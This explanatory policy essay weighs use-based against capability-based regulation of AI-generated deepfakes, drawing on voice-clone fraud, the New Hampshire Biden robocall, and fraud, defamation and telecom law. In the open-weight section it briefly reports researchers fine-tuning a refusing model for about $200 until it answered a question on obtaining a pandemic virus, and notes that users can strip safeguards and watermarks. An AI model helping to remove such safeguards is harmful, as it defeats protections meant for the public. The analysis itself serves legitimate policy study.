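# Regulating the Deceptive Use of AI-Generated Media Instead of the Power to Generate It

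## How a synthetic deception reaches its victim, and where law can act

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person, place or event and could pass as authentic. Definitions vary, and the differences matter once a definition is written into a statute. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technology, defines a deepfake by whether it creates a credible false impression about who did what, when or where. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper from the advocacy group Control AI, adds that the person shown must not have consented.

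Governments can try to reduce the harm at two points. Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI outputs, such as playing a cloned voice over the phone to get money. Capability-based regulation governs what a model or tool can produce, before anyone misuses it. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, recommend that regulators generally target applications and consequences, and write rules about the technology itself only in narrow circumstances. Miotti and Wasil think that punishing only users will fail, and that law must make deepfakes extremely difficult to create. Much of this disagreement is about who, along the path from model to victim, can know that a deception is under way.

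### One clip, four uses

Suppose a woman is running for mayor, and someone uses an ordinary voice-cloning tool and recordings of her speeches to make a 30-second clip. In it, her voice gives her name, asks the listener to move $40,000 to a new account by tonight, and adds that nobody should tell the treasurer until it is done. The same file can then go to four places:

- A fraudster rings a clerk in the campaign's accounts office and plays it. The clerk knows the voice and sends the money.
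- A rival's supporters put it in an attack advertisement, with no notice that it is AI-made, as though somebody had caught her hiding campaign funds.
- A comedy programme plays it from the mouth of a felt puppet in a burglar's mask.
- A film-maker uses it to dub a scene in which the candidate, who agreed in writing to the cloning, has a cameo as a crooked politician.

The call and the advertisement deceive people, while the parody and the dubbing do not, even though the comedians never asked her permission. The difference lies in who plays the clip, to whom, and in what context, not in the audio itself.

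Real cases are harder to classify. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, Thrive LA, a political spending group that backed Mayor Karen Bass, advertised a phone line for "Nithya Raman Realty". Callers heard an AI-generated voice speaking as Bass's challenger, Nithya Raman. "I'm as imaginary as my campaign promises," it told one news station, according to IANS's *Indian American Nithya Raman faces DSA rift* (2026). Raman's campaign complained to the state and city ethics regulators that the line broke laws on deceptive election media and AI disclosure. The group's director called it satire that nobody would mistake for a real person. Neither regulator had ruled by 28 October. Where the phone line falls between the advertisement and the parody depends on what callers believed.

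The transfer call also has real counterparts. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that, three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, the FBI warned that fraudsters use AI tools to imitate candidates and campaigns and solicit fake contributions.

### From the model to the victim

The chain starts with a developer, who trains a speech model on many recordings. The developer controls the training data, any refusals built into the model and the terms of release, but knows almost nothing about the candidate's clip, which does not exist yet. Wang and Barocas contrast this with older predictive systems, such as tenant-screening software, whose makers know the final use and often work on it with the customer. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and courts seldom impose liability for harm that a defendant could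 not foresee. Nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Wang and Barocas still hold developers partly responsible, since there are only a few of them and they keep control over the systems they release. The law can require a developer to test for misuse or keep illegal material out of the training data or, at the strictest, ban building or releasing the model.

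How a developer releases a model determines how much control anyone has over it afterwards. With a hosted model, users send requests to a company's own servers. The company can require accounts, log and limit requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user or patch the model, as Miotti and Wasil describe. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (the numbers set during training). The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. The file also crosses borders easily, so a use that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

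Someone then builds a tool on the model, such as a website that reads typed text aloud in any voice the user uploads. The toolmaker may be the developer or a separate firm that has trained the model further. It also knows what it advertises the tool for, who holds an account and, if it looks, the script and voice in each request. It still cannot tell the fraudster's request from the comedian's, because the two are identical. It could require proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, which would allow the film dubbing but block both the fraudster and the puppet. The law can require such safeguards, or make the firm pay for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.

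Splitting responsibility between developer and toolmaker is hard. Under product liability law, suppliers of components generally escape liability if their own part was sound. Wang and Barocas point out that this doctrine depends on being able to tell the component from the finished product. Further training alters the model itself, and afterwards nobody can separate the two firms' contributions. Miotti and Wasil would also extend duties to companies that rent out computing power, and have them check who their customers are, as banks do.

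The user who requests the clip is the first person in the chain who can know what it is for. A legislature can therefore punish making a clip with intent to defraud without punishing the comedian. But even the user may not know how the clip will later be used, since another person may extract the puppet's audio and put it in an advertisement without the puppet.

At this point, someone may mark or label the clip as AI-made. The toolmaker can embed a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata record, that lets software recognise the clip as AI-made. The user or publisher can add a disclosure label, a notice that people see or hear. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides its duties roughly this way. Machine-readable marks are appealing largely because a toolmaker can add them to every output without knowing the user's purpose. A user who means to deceive, however, has a strong reason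 to leave off the disclosure label.

The person who creates deceptive media often leaves its distribution to others. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer used AI to generate a message that sounded like President Biden and sent it to New Hampshire voters two days before the state's primary, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025). The message told them to save their vote for November. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, sued Kramer and the companies it accused of helping to send the calls. The court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) with two of those companies is based on the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and New Hampshire's election laws. The two federal statutes are decades older than convincing voice clones. According to the League, the companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate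 voters" and agreed to a compliance plan.

The telephone carrier also paid a $1 million fine to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, for violating caller ID authentication rules, according to Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI generated voice scams impersonating government officials*. Those rules require a carrier to check whether a caller is entitled to the number on the recipient's screen, which it can do without judging whether the voice is Biden's.

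An attack advertisement is more likely to spread through a social media platform, which controls what it recommends and removes. When a user uploads the clip, the platform has little information for judging whether it is deceptive. After the candidate complains, the platform at least knows there is a dispute, and a legislature can make that complaint trigger a duty, such as removing the clip within a fixed time. Delay is harmful because recommendation systems can spread a fake widely and, as Gazis and colleagues observe, generating one takes fewer resources than authenticating a recording thoroughly.

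The person who finally hears the clip and acts on it usually knows the least about it. On 3 December 2026 a 23-second recording appeared on X in which a voice like Mayor Bass's disparages immigrants. Bass says it is AI-generated, while a man who shared it said that AI tools had verified it as authentic, according to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). A listener who has only the recording cannot tell who is right. The clerk in the running example is in a better position because she can hang up and call the candidate back on a known number. Rules on payment procedures can govern that step without mentioning AI. The losses justify some attention to this step. Americans lost roughly $800 million to government impersonation scams in 2025, with or without AI, according to FBI figures in FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in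 2025*.

### The legal ideas

After-the-fact liability means having to pay or facing punishment once harm has happened. Advance rules, such as the caller ID check or a possible watermark requirement, apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Kramer's case shows how after-the-fact liability can fail even when everyone knows who was responsible. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A federal court later ordered him to pay three voters $22,500, but he said he would not pay that or a $6 million FCC fine (Insurance Journal, 2025). Advance rules avoid some of this trouble, but they burden comedians and film-makers as well as fraudsters.

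A knowledge requirement is the state of mind that a claimant or prosecutor must prove. It may be intent to deceive, knowledge that the recording is fake, recklessness about whether it is, or negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In American defamation law, public officials must prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The Supreme Court set that standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and courts apply it to candidates too. It therefore probably protects a voter who reposts the attack advertisement in good faith, but not the people who commissioned the clone. The requirement also determines how far up the chain a law reaches. Developers hardly ever know about a particular deception, so a statute that requires knowledge will in practice reach only users and distributors, while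 one that requires only negligence can also reach the toolmaker and the developer.

In American law, the First Amendment also limits regulation, because it protects a good deal of false and offensive speech. A restriction is content-based if it applies because of what someone says, as a ban on misleading AI audio of candidates does. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, so the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts use for many content-neutral rules, the government needs an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Election deepfake statutes have to survive these tests. Fraud and defamation are long-standing exceptions to free-speech protection, within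 limits such as actual malice. Parody gets strong protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected even a vicious, invented advertisement about a public figure.

Platforms have a separate defence under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. If the attack advertisement defames the candidate, she can generally sue whoever made it but not the site that carried it. The defence has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. It also covers only material that others supply, so it is doubtful whether it protects a company whose own model produced the audio.

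### Bans, safeguards and marks

People who argue about "banning deepfakes" often mean different measures. A capability ban makes it unlawful to build or supply a tool that can clone a voice, which removes the lawful source of the clip for all four uses, including the agreed dubbing. A safeguard requirement leaves the tool on the market but obliges whoever runs it to hinder misuse, for example with a consent check. A marking requirement lets everyone make the clip if it carries a sign of its origin, but this does little to help a clerk who hears it over the telephone.

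Much of what Miotti and Wasil call a ban consists of safeguards, with liability for developers and providers who fail to take reasonable steps. For open-weight models, a duty to install safeguards that users cannot easily get around comes close to a ban on releasing the parameters, because anyone who downloads them can modify them. Miotti and Wasil appear to accept this, since under their plan malicious users could reach the technology only through a hosted service.

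Deception is also only one of the harms AI-generated media can cause. As fakes become common, authentic recordings become easier to dismiss, and a politician caught on a real recording can claim it was made with AI. Gazis and colleagues use the established term for this, the "liar's dividend". A rule against deceptive clips may make such denials less plausible by reducing the number of fakes, but it doesn't help anyone prove that a real recording is real.

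Sexual images are even harder to address with an approach built around deception. Many sites that distribute deepfake pornography openly label it as AI-generated, as Miotti and Wasil note, but the women in it still suffer humiliation and distress. Legislators have started to ban the tools that make such images, and even Wang and Barocas, who generally prefer rules about use, think compulsory filters on image generators may be justified here.

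## The arguments for regulating deception and leaving generation alone

People who want the law to punish deception and leave generation alone give several independent reasons. Three writers have made much of the case. Dean Ball wrote a detailed proposal on deepfakes while at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, wrote against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, also opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed. Howard's and Ng's arguments concern AI models in general, so they may not all fit fake media equally well.

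### What the maker of a tool can know

A cloned clip of a candidate's voice can be used in a comedy sketch or in a fraud, and whether it does harm depends on how someone uses it. A rule about the voice-cloning tool applies before anyone uses the clip, so it has to block both uses or allow both.

Wang and Barocas make a more general version of this argument. Software for screening tenants and software for screening job applicants are both used to make decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. But people use a single generative model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code. These uses share only technical facts about the model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which predict harm poorly. Wang and Barocas conclude that rules based on these facts end up broad but shallow.

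Some tools are much less general, however. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) single out voice-cloning services and deepfake generators as "ripe targets for regulation or prohibition". They accept that game and film studios may have honest uses for these tools, but worry more about how easily people can use them for large-scale fraud and harassment. They don't estimate how the honest uses compare with the dishonest ones, which a legislator would most want to know before banning a tool.

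How much a restriction burdens honest users also depends on their alternatives. If a consent check kept the comedy programme from cloning the candidate's voice, the programme could hire an impressionist. A fraudster could hire one too, but an impressionist couldn't make a thousand calls a day. So the argument from context is strong against a ban on voice cloning but much weaker against a safeguard like a consent check.

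A related argument is that the maker of a general tool cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compares an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser in this respect. Howard expects that if the law makes creators liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will create general tools.

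The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned fake product reviews without going after the makers of the models that can write them. Ng approves of this in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, because he doesn't see how a model could tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who wants a fake one when both can type the same request.

Howard's version of the argument applies to requiring a guarantee, which the main proposal for upstream duties on deepfakes doesn't require. Miotti and Wasil want developers and providers to be liable for negligence, with banking as the model. A bank can't tell from one transfer whether a customer is laundering money, but the law still requires it to verify the customer's identity, monitor the account and report activity that looks illegal. A hosted voice service could likewise detect one account cloning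 forty strangers' voices in a weekend, even if each request looked innocent.

Ng's example also fits text better than voice cloning. A toolmaker can't tell from a request for a review whether it came from a customer or a spammer, but when someone asks to clone a voice, the toolmaker can check whether the person whose voice it is has consented.

Another of Miotti and Wasil's precedents fits AI-generated media less well. Manufacturers of GPS chips must make them stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can put them in weapons. This works because missiles travel faster than hikers and delivery vans. The candidate's clip has no property like speed that distinguishes the fraud from film dubbing.

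The argument about developers reached federal policy in March 2026, when the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out recommendations for Congress. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the framework recommends that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models, but that they keep their general laws against fraud. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests that the framework leaves room for a liability shield like the one that protects gun manufacturers. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, complained to The Washington Times (2026) that the plan offers "no path to accountability for AI developers".

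Howard and Ng's premise doesn't justify protection that broad. A developer who can't tell a fraudster from a comedian has a fair claim to protection, but a company that left an account open after ten complaints about it could tell the difference.

### Whether prevention can work

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, Ball (2024) distinguishes laws that place requirements on developers, platforms and other firms in advance, to stop deceptive content from spreading, from laws that make a person liable after spreading it. Ball argues that advance requirements depend on unreliable technology for recognising synthetic content, while a law against distributing malicious fakes gives courts the familiar task of deciding whether a particular defendant did a particular thing with a particular intent. He concludes that legislatures should write the second kind of law, because a mandate that nobody can meet creates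 only "the illusion of safety" and firms still have to pay for trying to comply.

Ball's main example is AB 3211, a 2024 California bill. It would have required all AI-generated content to carry watermarks that were "difficult to remove", a phrase it did not define. Websites with more than two million Californian users would have had to label both synthetic and non-synthetic content. AI developers of any size would have had to supply a detection tool, test it against attacks and send the state the results. Ball doubts that platforms can do the labelling, and points out that individual graduate students maintain some of the open-source projects the bill covered. The bill passed the Assembly unanimously and had OpenAI's support, but never became law.

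Ball does not think existing law is good enough either. Some states give people no legal right over the use of their likeness, and others protect only public figures. Many allow a lawsuit only if the misuse was commercial, and some leave out voices. The candidate could fall into both of the last two gaps, since the attack advertisement is political and uses only her voice. Ball proposes a statute against distributing a digital replica of someone with malicious or deceptive intent, but he would not make it a crime merely to create one.

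Other writers make the point about impossibility more broadly. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) calls hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible and argues for guardrails on its use instead. A commentary in *Fortune* (2026) argues that tests before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. But it recommends continuously evaluating AI systems in the real world, which is still oversight of the technology.

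These writers show only that prevention can't be perfect, but imperfect prevention can still help, as seat belts do. Ball also compares typical prevention with prosecution when the evidence is good. His proposal covers people who "provably" distribute malicious fakes, which leaves out anyone who can't be found or whose intent can't be proved. Arbel and colleagues list common problems with acting after the harm is done: courts lack time and money, harms are hard to trace to a particular wrongdoer, cases move slowly, and penalties may be too small to deter.

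Ball's own scheme would also do little for the candidate. It would give platforms about ten business days to remove malicious content after a victim's request. If the attack advertisement appeared a week before the vote, a platform could leave it up until after the election and still comply. Ball would also make exceptions for satire, newsworthy events and political speech, and the political speech exception might cover the advertisement.

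### The case for duties along the whole chain

Miotti and Wasil start from the deepfake supply chain. Billions of people could make a deepfake, some of them with free apps that take less than 30 seconds. A regulator can far more easily watch the handful of developers and the companies that offer models to the public and rent out computing power.

Their plan gives everyone in the chain a duty:

- Developers must build in techniques that stop a model from producing deepfakes, show that users can't easily get around them, and guarantee that the training data contain no illegal material.
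- Companies that provide models or computing power must monitor how customers use them, and detect and cut off the malicious ones.
- Anyone who creates or spreads a deepfake commits a crime, and victims can sue.

Miotti and Wasil test their plan on real cases. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfake advertisements of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, circulated on social media. One of them promoted an investment scam. Someone had spent over $15,000 promoting the advertisements on Facebook, and they may have reached 400,000 people. The group responsible had been caught in a similar scam months before, and Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against it. The case supports their plan, because a law that relies on prosecution does nothing if nobody prosecutes a repeat offender, while a provider with a duty to cut the group off might have slowed it down.

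They predicted that existing law might reach the creator of the fake Biden calls but would give the companies whose services made the fake no reason to change anything. The fine and the settlement that followed reached other companies, but only ones involved in distributing the message, and neither put any duty on a toolmaker.

On free speech, Miotti and Wasil reply that copyright and defamation law already restrict speech, with exceptions for parody and the like, and that a deepfake law could copy those exceptions. The comparison is only partly convincing. A judge in a defamation case has the finished work and knows who published it, where and to whom. A voice tool that must refuse deepfakes has to accept or refuse a request before the work is made or published, so it will probably refuse parodies too.

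Arbel and colleagues argue for a wider approach they call systemic regulation, which would govern AI as a technology from research to release. They give four reasons. Some risks are inherent in the technology and arise wherever it is used. Writing a separate law for every harm is slow and leaves gaps. Regulators can't track every use of a general-purpose system. And new harms will appear that nobody predicted.

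They also argue that when a technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can work out how likely that is, the best policy is the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad, an approach known as maximin. They want regulators to approve AI systems before firms develop or deploy them, perhaps through licences. They also want lawsuits and laws on specific harms such as AI fraud. They say they don't want to ban AI research.

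Much of this has little to do with fake media. Worst-case reasoning applies to catastrophes, and a $40,000 fraud isn't one. Their point about social trust is more relevant. Once voices are easy to clone, people have reason to doubt every call, including genuine ones. If the campaign sues the fraudster and wins, it gets its money back, but nobody compensates the others who can no longer trust a familiar voice on the phone.

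The two sides agree on much. Ng argues that law should regulate applications because the builder of a general model can't control what others do with it. Arbel and colleagues say that regulators often can't control those uses either, and conclude that law should regulate the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

The argument from open-weight models goes like this:

1. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back.
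2. Anyone who means to deceive can use a downloaded copy and remove its safeguards.
3. So a rule about what models can do restrains only the people who obey it.

The first claim is true, and Miotti and Wasil agree with it. There is good evidence for the second. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model from Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but it answered after the researchers spent about $200 on further training.

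The conclusion is too strong, because not everyone who could switch to a downloaded model will. Suppose 100 people want to clone the candidate's voice without her permission, and 60 of them would try the first website they found and give up when it asked for proof of consent. The check would stop those 60 even if the other 40 downloaded a model. These numbers are invented, and neither Ball nor Miotti and Wasil give real ones. The proportion probably varies with the offence, since a professional fraud ring will learn to run its own model but an angry campaign volunteer may not bother.

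Regulating generation also comes too late for tools that people already have. DeepFaceLab, a tool made for deepfakes, runs on users' own computers, and a rule on the next such tool would not take it away from them. But because a release is permanent, the same reasoning supports acting before a new capability is released.

National borders also limit the effect of upstream rules. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), another critique of SB 1047 from Answer.AI, named three of the strongest open models of the time, one from Meta in California and two from Chinese companies. The essay also argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that a version that covered them would block large open-source development entirely. That loss would be hard to justify if foreign models remained available for download.

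The objection that capability rules bind only people who comply also applies to watermarking requirements. Ball concedes that as long as open models are legal, users will be able to remove the code that adds a watermark. Anyone who rejects capability rules on this ground therefore can't rely on machine-readable marks to catch a fraudster's clip. Distribution rules that depend on marks have the same problem. A platform that labels only marked media will label a film-maker's dubbing but miss an unmarked attack advertisement, and the missing label may make the advertisement look more authentic.

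The rules that remain most effective when model weights are open are those that don't depend on anything built into the tool. Examples are fraud law, removal after a complaint, the caller ID check and the clerk's habit of calling back. Most of these work only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Ball's recommendations are fairly consistent with this. He would require the use of watermark detectors only for documents that people submit to courts and state agencies under penalty of perjury, and he would treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

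### Small firms and lasting laws

Howard and Ball also worry about competition, as does the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest because it invests in technology start-ups. Audits, reports and legal advice cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large one can spread the expense over far more customers. Advance rules therefore drive out small developers and leave the public with fewer products. Howard also argues that open development is safer because it lets more experts look for faults, while a few dominant firms become single points of failure.

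The usual answer is to exempt small developers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Ball similarly limits takedown duties to the largest platforms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) later proposed that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

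For fake media, though, a law that exempts small developers will miss many of the tools that fraudsters use, because a voice-cloning tool doesn't have to be large or expensive to do damage. Without the exemption, Howard's complaint applies again. A negligence standard might help, because courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk, but a graduate student would still have to pay a lawyer to find out which precautions are reasonable.

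The complaint also applies to fewer bills than the debate over it suggests. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills and found that most don't regulate how developers build AI systems.

The last argument is that new technology doesn't make a law obsolete if the law describes the act rather than the tool. Ng praises the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill with civil penalties for creating and distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, because it applies whether the culprit used an image model or drew the picture pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint. An article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as evidence. Legislators wrote it before algorithms were common in medicine, and it still governs how AI tools handle patient data. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) treats technology neutrality as a general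 principle, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that "the law must not chase" technology, however fast it moves.

Ball is also concerned that if a statute requires one particular system for recording where a file came from, firms may have to keep using it after a better one becomes available.

Old, technology-neutral laws can last a long time without fitting new technology very well. The gaps Ball found are in laws that predate generative AI, some of which never mention voices because imitating one convincingly used to take a rare talent. HIPAA is also an odd example of leaving technology alone, since it requires organisations to protect patient data before any harm occurs. A law can be neutral about technology and still impose duties in advance. For example, a statute could require anyone who sells realistic imitations of real people's voices to get those people's consent, whether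 a human impressionist or software produces the imitation.

### Mixed proposals, facts and values

Few of these writers want only rules on use. A proposal in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* to regulate the use of AI includes identity checks and gated access. Identity checks apply to everyone who opens an account, though most will never deceive anyone, and Howard and Ball dislike rules on tools for the same reason. Wang and Barocas want rules on use to cover the entire chain of risk. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) argues that regulators should look at AI systems together with the people who use them, citing deepfakes as an example. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) thinks that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the most advanced models. Most of these writers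 differ mainly on how much to require upstream, and from whom.

Part of that is a question of fact. Researchers could measure how many would-be deceivers give up when a hosted tool refuses them, how often police or victims identify the person behind a clip, how many lawful projects a consent check turns away, and how many small developers quit under a new duty. Without such counts, people read the same figures differently. Ball reports that deepfakes rose from 0.2 percent of online fraud incidents in 2022 to 2.6 percent in 2023, and concludes that they are still a small part of the problem. But that share grew thirteenfold in a year, and anyone who expects the growth to continue will value prevention more.

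Calling a watermark requirement "impossible" combines a factual claim with a judgement. Engineers can test whether users can strip out a watermark, but whether a legislature should drop the requirement because some users will do so depends on how much failure it is willing to accept.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose everyone agreed that a consent check stops 60 fraudulent clones and 5 parodies. Some people would still oppose it because they think the state should not obstruct lawful speech to make fraud harder. People would also disagree about who should bear the campaign's $40,000 loss if the fraudster has vanished. Howard's position leaves the loss with the campaign, while Miotti and Wasil would shift it to the toolmaker if the toolmaker was careless. Arbel and colleagues recommend maximin because nobody can put probabilities on the worst outcomes, so whether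 to accept it depends on how much caution a person thinks is right.

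## Fraud, impersonation and defamation law applied to synthetic media

Fraud and defamation law are centuries older than sound recording. Fraud law compensates someone who lost out, usually financially, by believing a lie, and defamation law compensates someone whose reputation was damaged by a falsehood. Neither depends on how the falsehood was made, so opponents of rules on generation can argue that much of the law they want already exists.

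A claimant must prove every element of a claim. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Steve Kramer lists the elements of fraud as a false representation of a material fact, knowledge that it is false, intent to deceive, and action by the victim in reliance on it. To recover money in court, the victim must also show a loss. Defamation requires a false and damaging factual statement about an identifiable person, publication (meaning at least one other person receives it), fault, and damage.

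Here is how the clip of the mayoral candidate's voice fares in three of its uses:

| Element | Transfer call | Attack advertisement | Puppet parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: false statement of material fact | Yes, the caller is not the candidate | Yes, she never said it | No, nobody takes it for her |
| Fraud: knowledge | Yes | Yes, for whoever commissioned it | No lie to know about |
| Fraud: intent to induce reliance | Yes, by the clerk | Yes, by voters | No |
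| Fraud: actual reliance | Yes, the clerk pays | Perhaps, if votes change | No |
| Fraud: loss | $40,000 | No money or property | None |
| Defamation: false factual statement about an identifiable person | Yes, but it hardly harms her reputation | Yes, that she hid campaign funds | No |
| Defamation: publication | Yes, to the clerk | Yes, to viewers | Yes, to the audience |
| Defamation: fault | Yes | Yes for the makers, probably not for people who repost it in good faith | No |
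| Defamation: damage | Little or none | Probably | None that the law recognises |
| Likely result | Fraud | Possibly defamation | Neither |

The film dubbing raises neither claim, because the candidate agreed to it and the audience knows the film is fiction.

### Why the call is fraud and the advertisement is not

The false statement of fact is the name given at the beginning of the recording. The rest is mostly a request, which can't be true or false. The name is material because the clerk wouldn't move $40,000 for a stranger. It is easy to prove that the person who had the voice cloned knew the name was false. This is harder to prove against an accomplice who played the file without asking where it came from, but in New Hampshire, for example, conscious indifference to the truth is enough.

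Courts seldom excuse a deliberate liar because the victim was careless, so the fraudster is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the clerk should have been suspicious of a new account and an instruction not to tell the treasurer. The clerk's carelessness may matter more if the campaign tries to recover the money from its bank.

If the clerk hangs up, the campaign has no civil claim, since it has lost nothing. A prosecutor can still bring charges, because the federal wire fraud statute punishes the scheme itself. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove reliance or damages under that statute.

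The advertisement deceives far more people than the call, but its victims lose no money. A voter who changes her vote because of it loses something that fraud law doesn't usually protect. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court confined the federal fraud statutes to schemes to deprive people of traditional forms of property, and said that withholding valuable information doesn't qualify. If the advertisement ended with a false appeal for donations, it could be fraud.

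### What a cloned voice does to a defamation claim

The advertisement falsely claims that the candidate spoke these words and that she hid campaign funds. Her defamation case depends mainly on the second claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about a journalist's altered quotations, the Supreme Court held that changing someone's words makes a quotation false only if it materially changes the meaning. If the candidate had sent the same instruction by email, the makers could argue that their clip was substantially true, even though she never said it aloud. Defamation law protects her reputation but doesn't give her a general right to control her voice.

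Defamation law also doesn't cover lies that don't disgrace the person they're about. Truong's *Reputation (Not Taylor's Version)*, a law review note mainly about unintended falsehoods in AI-generated images, describes fake videos from early 2024 in which Taylor Swift appeared to support Donald Trump. One post had over 10.3 million views. Courts don't normally treat supporting a major party's candidate as shameful, so a lie about it may not be defamatory however many people believe it.

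Fault is often the hardest element for a public figure to prove, since she has to show actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. A convincing clone makes this even harder against anyone but its makers, because it is more believable that someone who reposted the clip was also fooled.

Proving damage may be fairly easy. Many states presume it when the falsehood accuses someone of a crime, so the candidate might not have to show how many votes she lost. But an award of damages cannot change the election result.

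A defamation suit over the parody would fail at the start because the parody makes no factual claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the jury had found that nobody could reasonably believe the magazine's advertisement described real events, and surely nobody could believe that of a puppet in a burglar's mask. The same rule would help defend the Los Angeles phone line that imitated Nithya Raman, since few listeners would think a real candidate had mocked her own campaign promises.

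### What the FTC and FCC have added

Agencies have filled some of the gaps with rules that have fewer elements to prove. In 2024 the FTC finalized its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The rule forbids posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers, or falsely claiming a connection with them. Violators may have to refund customers and pay up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. The agency doesn't have to find a victim who believed the impersonator and lost money. The legal news site Legal Dive reported that the agency also wanted a quicker way to recover money through the courts.

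The rule covers only "material" impersonation, meaning impersonation likely to affect what someone does about goods or services. It would apply if a fraudster cloned a sitting mayor's voice to sell fake building permits. The candidate in the example holds no office, and a campaign at best fits poorly within the rule's definition of a business, which includes non-profit organisations only if they provide goods or services. The attack advertisement also has nothing to do with goods or services.

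The rule left out private individuals, so in 2024 the FTC proposed a second rule to cover them and to extend liability beyond impersonators to the companies whose AI or payment tools they use. The agency later announced a hearing on the proposal, but in February 2026 the definitions in force still covered only government and business, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code.

The FTC's rule on fake reviews, also from 2024, bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, along with practices such as buying positive reviews. It applies whether the fake reviews are written by hand or with AI. The agency's only case against a toolmaker over fake reviews concerned the writing tool Rytr. The rule is hard to enforce, though. Ng, who approves of it, points out in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* that repeated wording used to make fake reviews easier to detect,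 but AI can now reword each one.

The FCC instead relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls, it ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial because, as JD Supra summarises the reasoning, no person is speaking the words. Callers may still use such voices if the people they call have agreed in advance (in writing, for telemarketing) or an exemption applies, although headlines called the ruling a ban. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that a caller can't avoid the rule by having a live agent operate the voice.

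A claim under this statute does not require proof of a lie. If the candidate cloned her own voice to remind supporters to vote, and said so at the start of the message, she could still need their consent to call their mobiles. That is a burden on honest users, although a small one compared with a ban on cloning. The consent rule covers mobile phones and home lines, so in the running example it would, oddly, apply if the fraudster rang the clerk's mobile but probably not if he rang the landline on her desk.

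### The New Hampshire robocall

Kramer's case tested many of these laws with a single recording. According to the FCC, he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician on the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. The magician used the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions within an hour and a half. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

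He also wanted the calls to show a number that voters would answer. He found one in campaign finance filings, the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. On Sunday evening Voice Broadcasting, using the equipment of its affiliate Life Corporation, placed 9,581 calls that showed this number. By about eight o'clock the former chair had received eleven calls from strangers.

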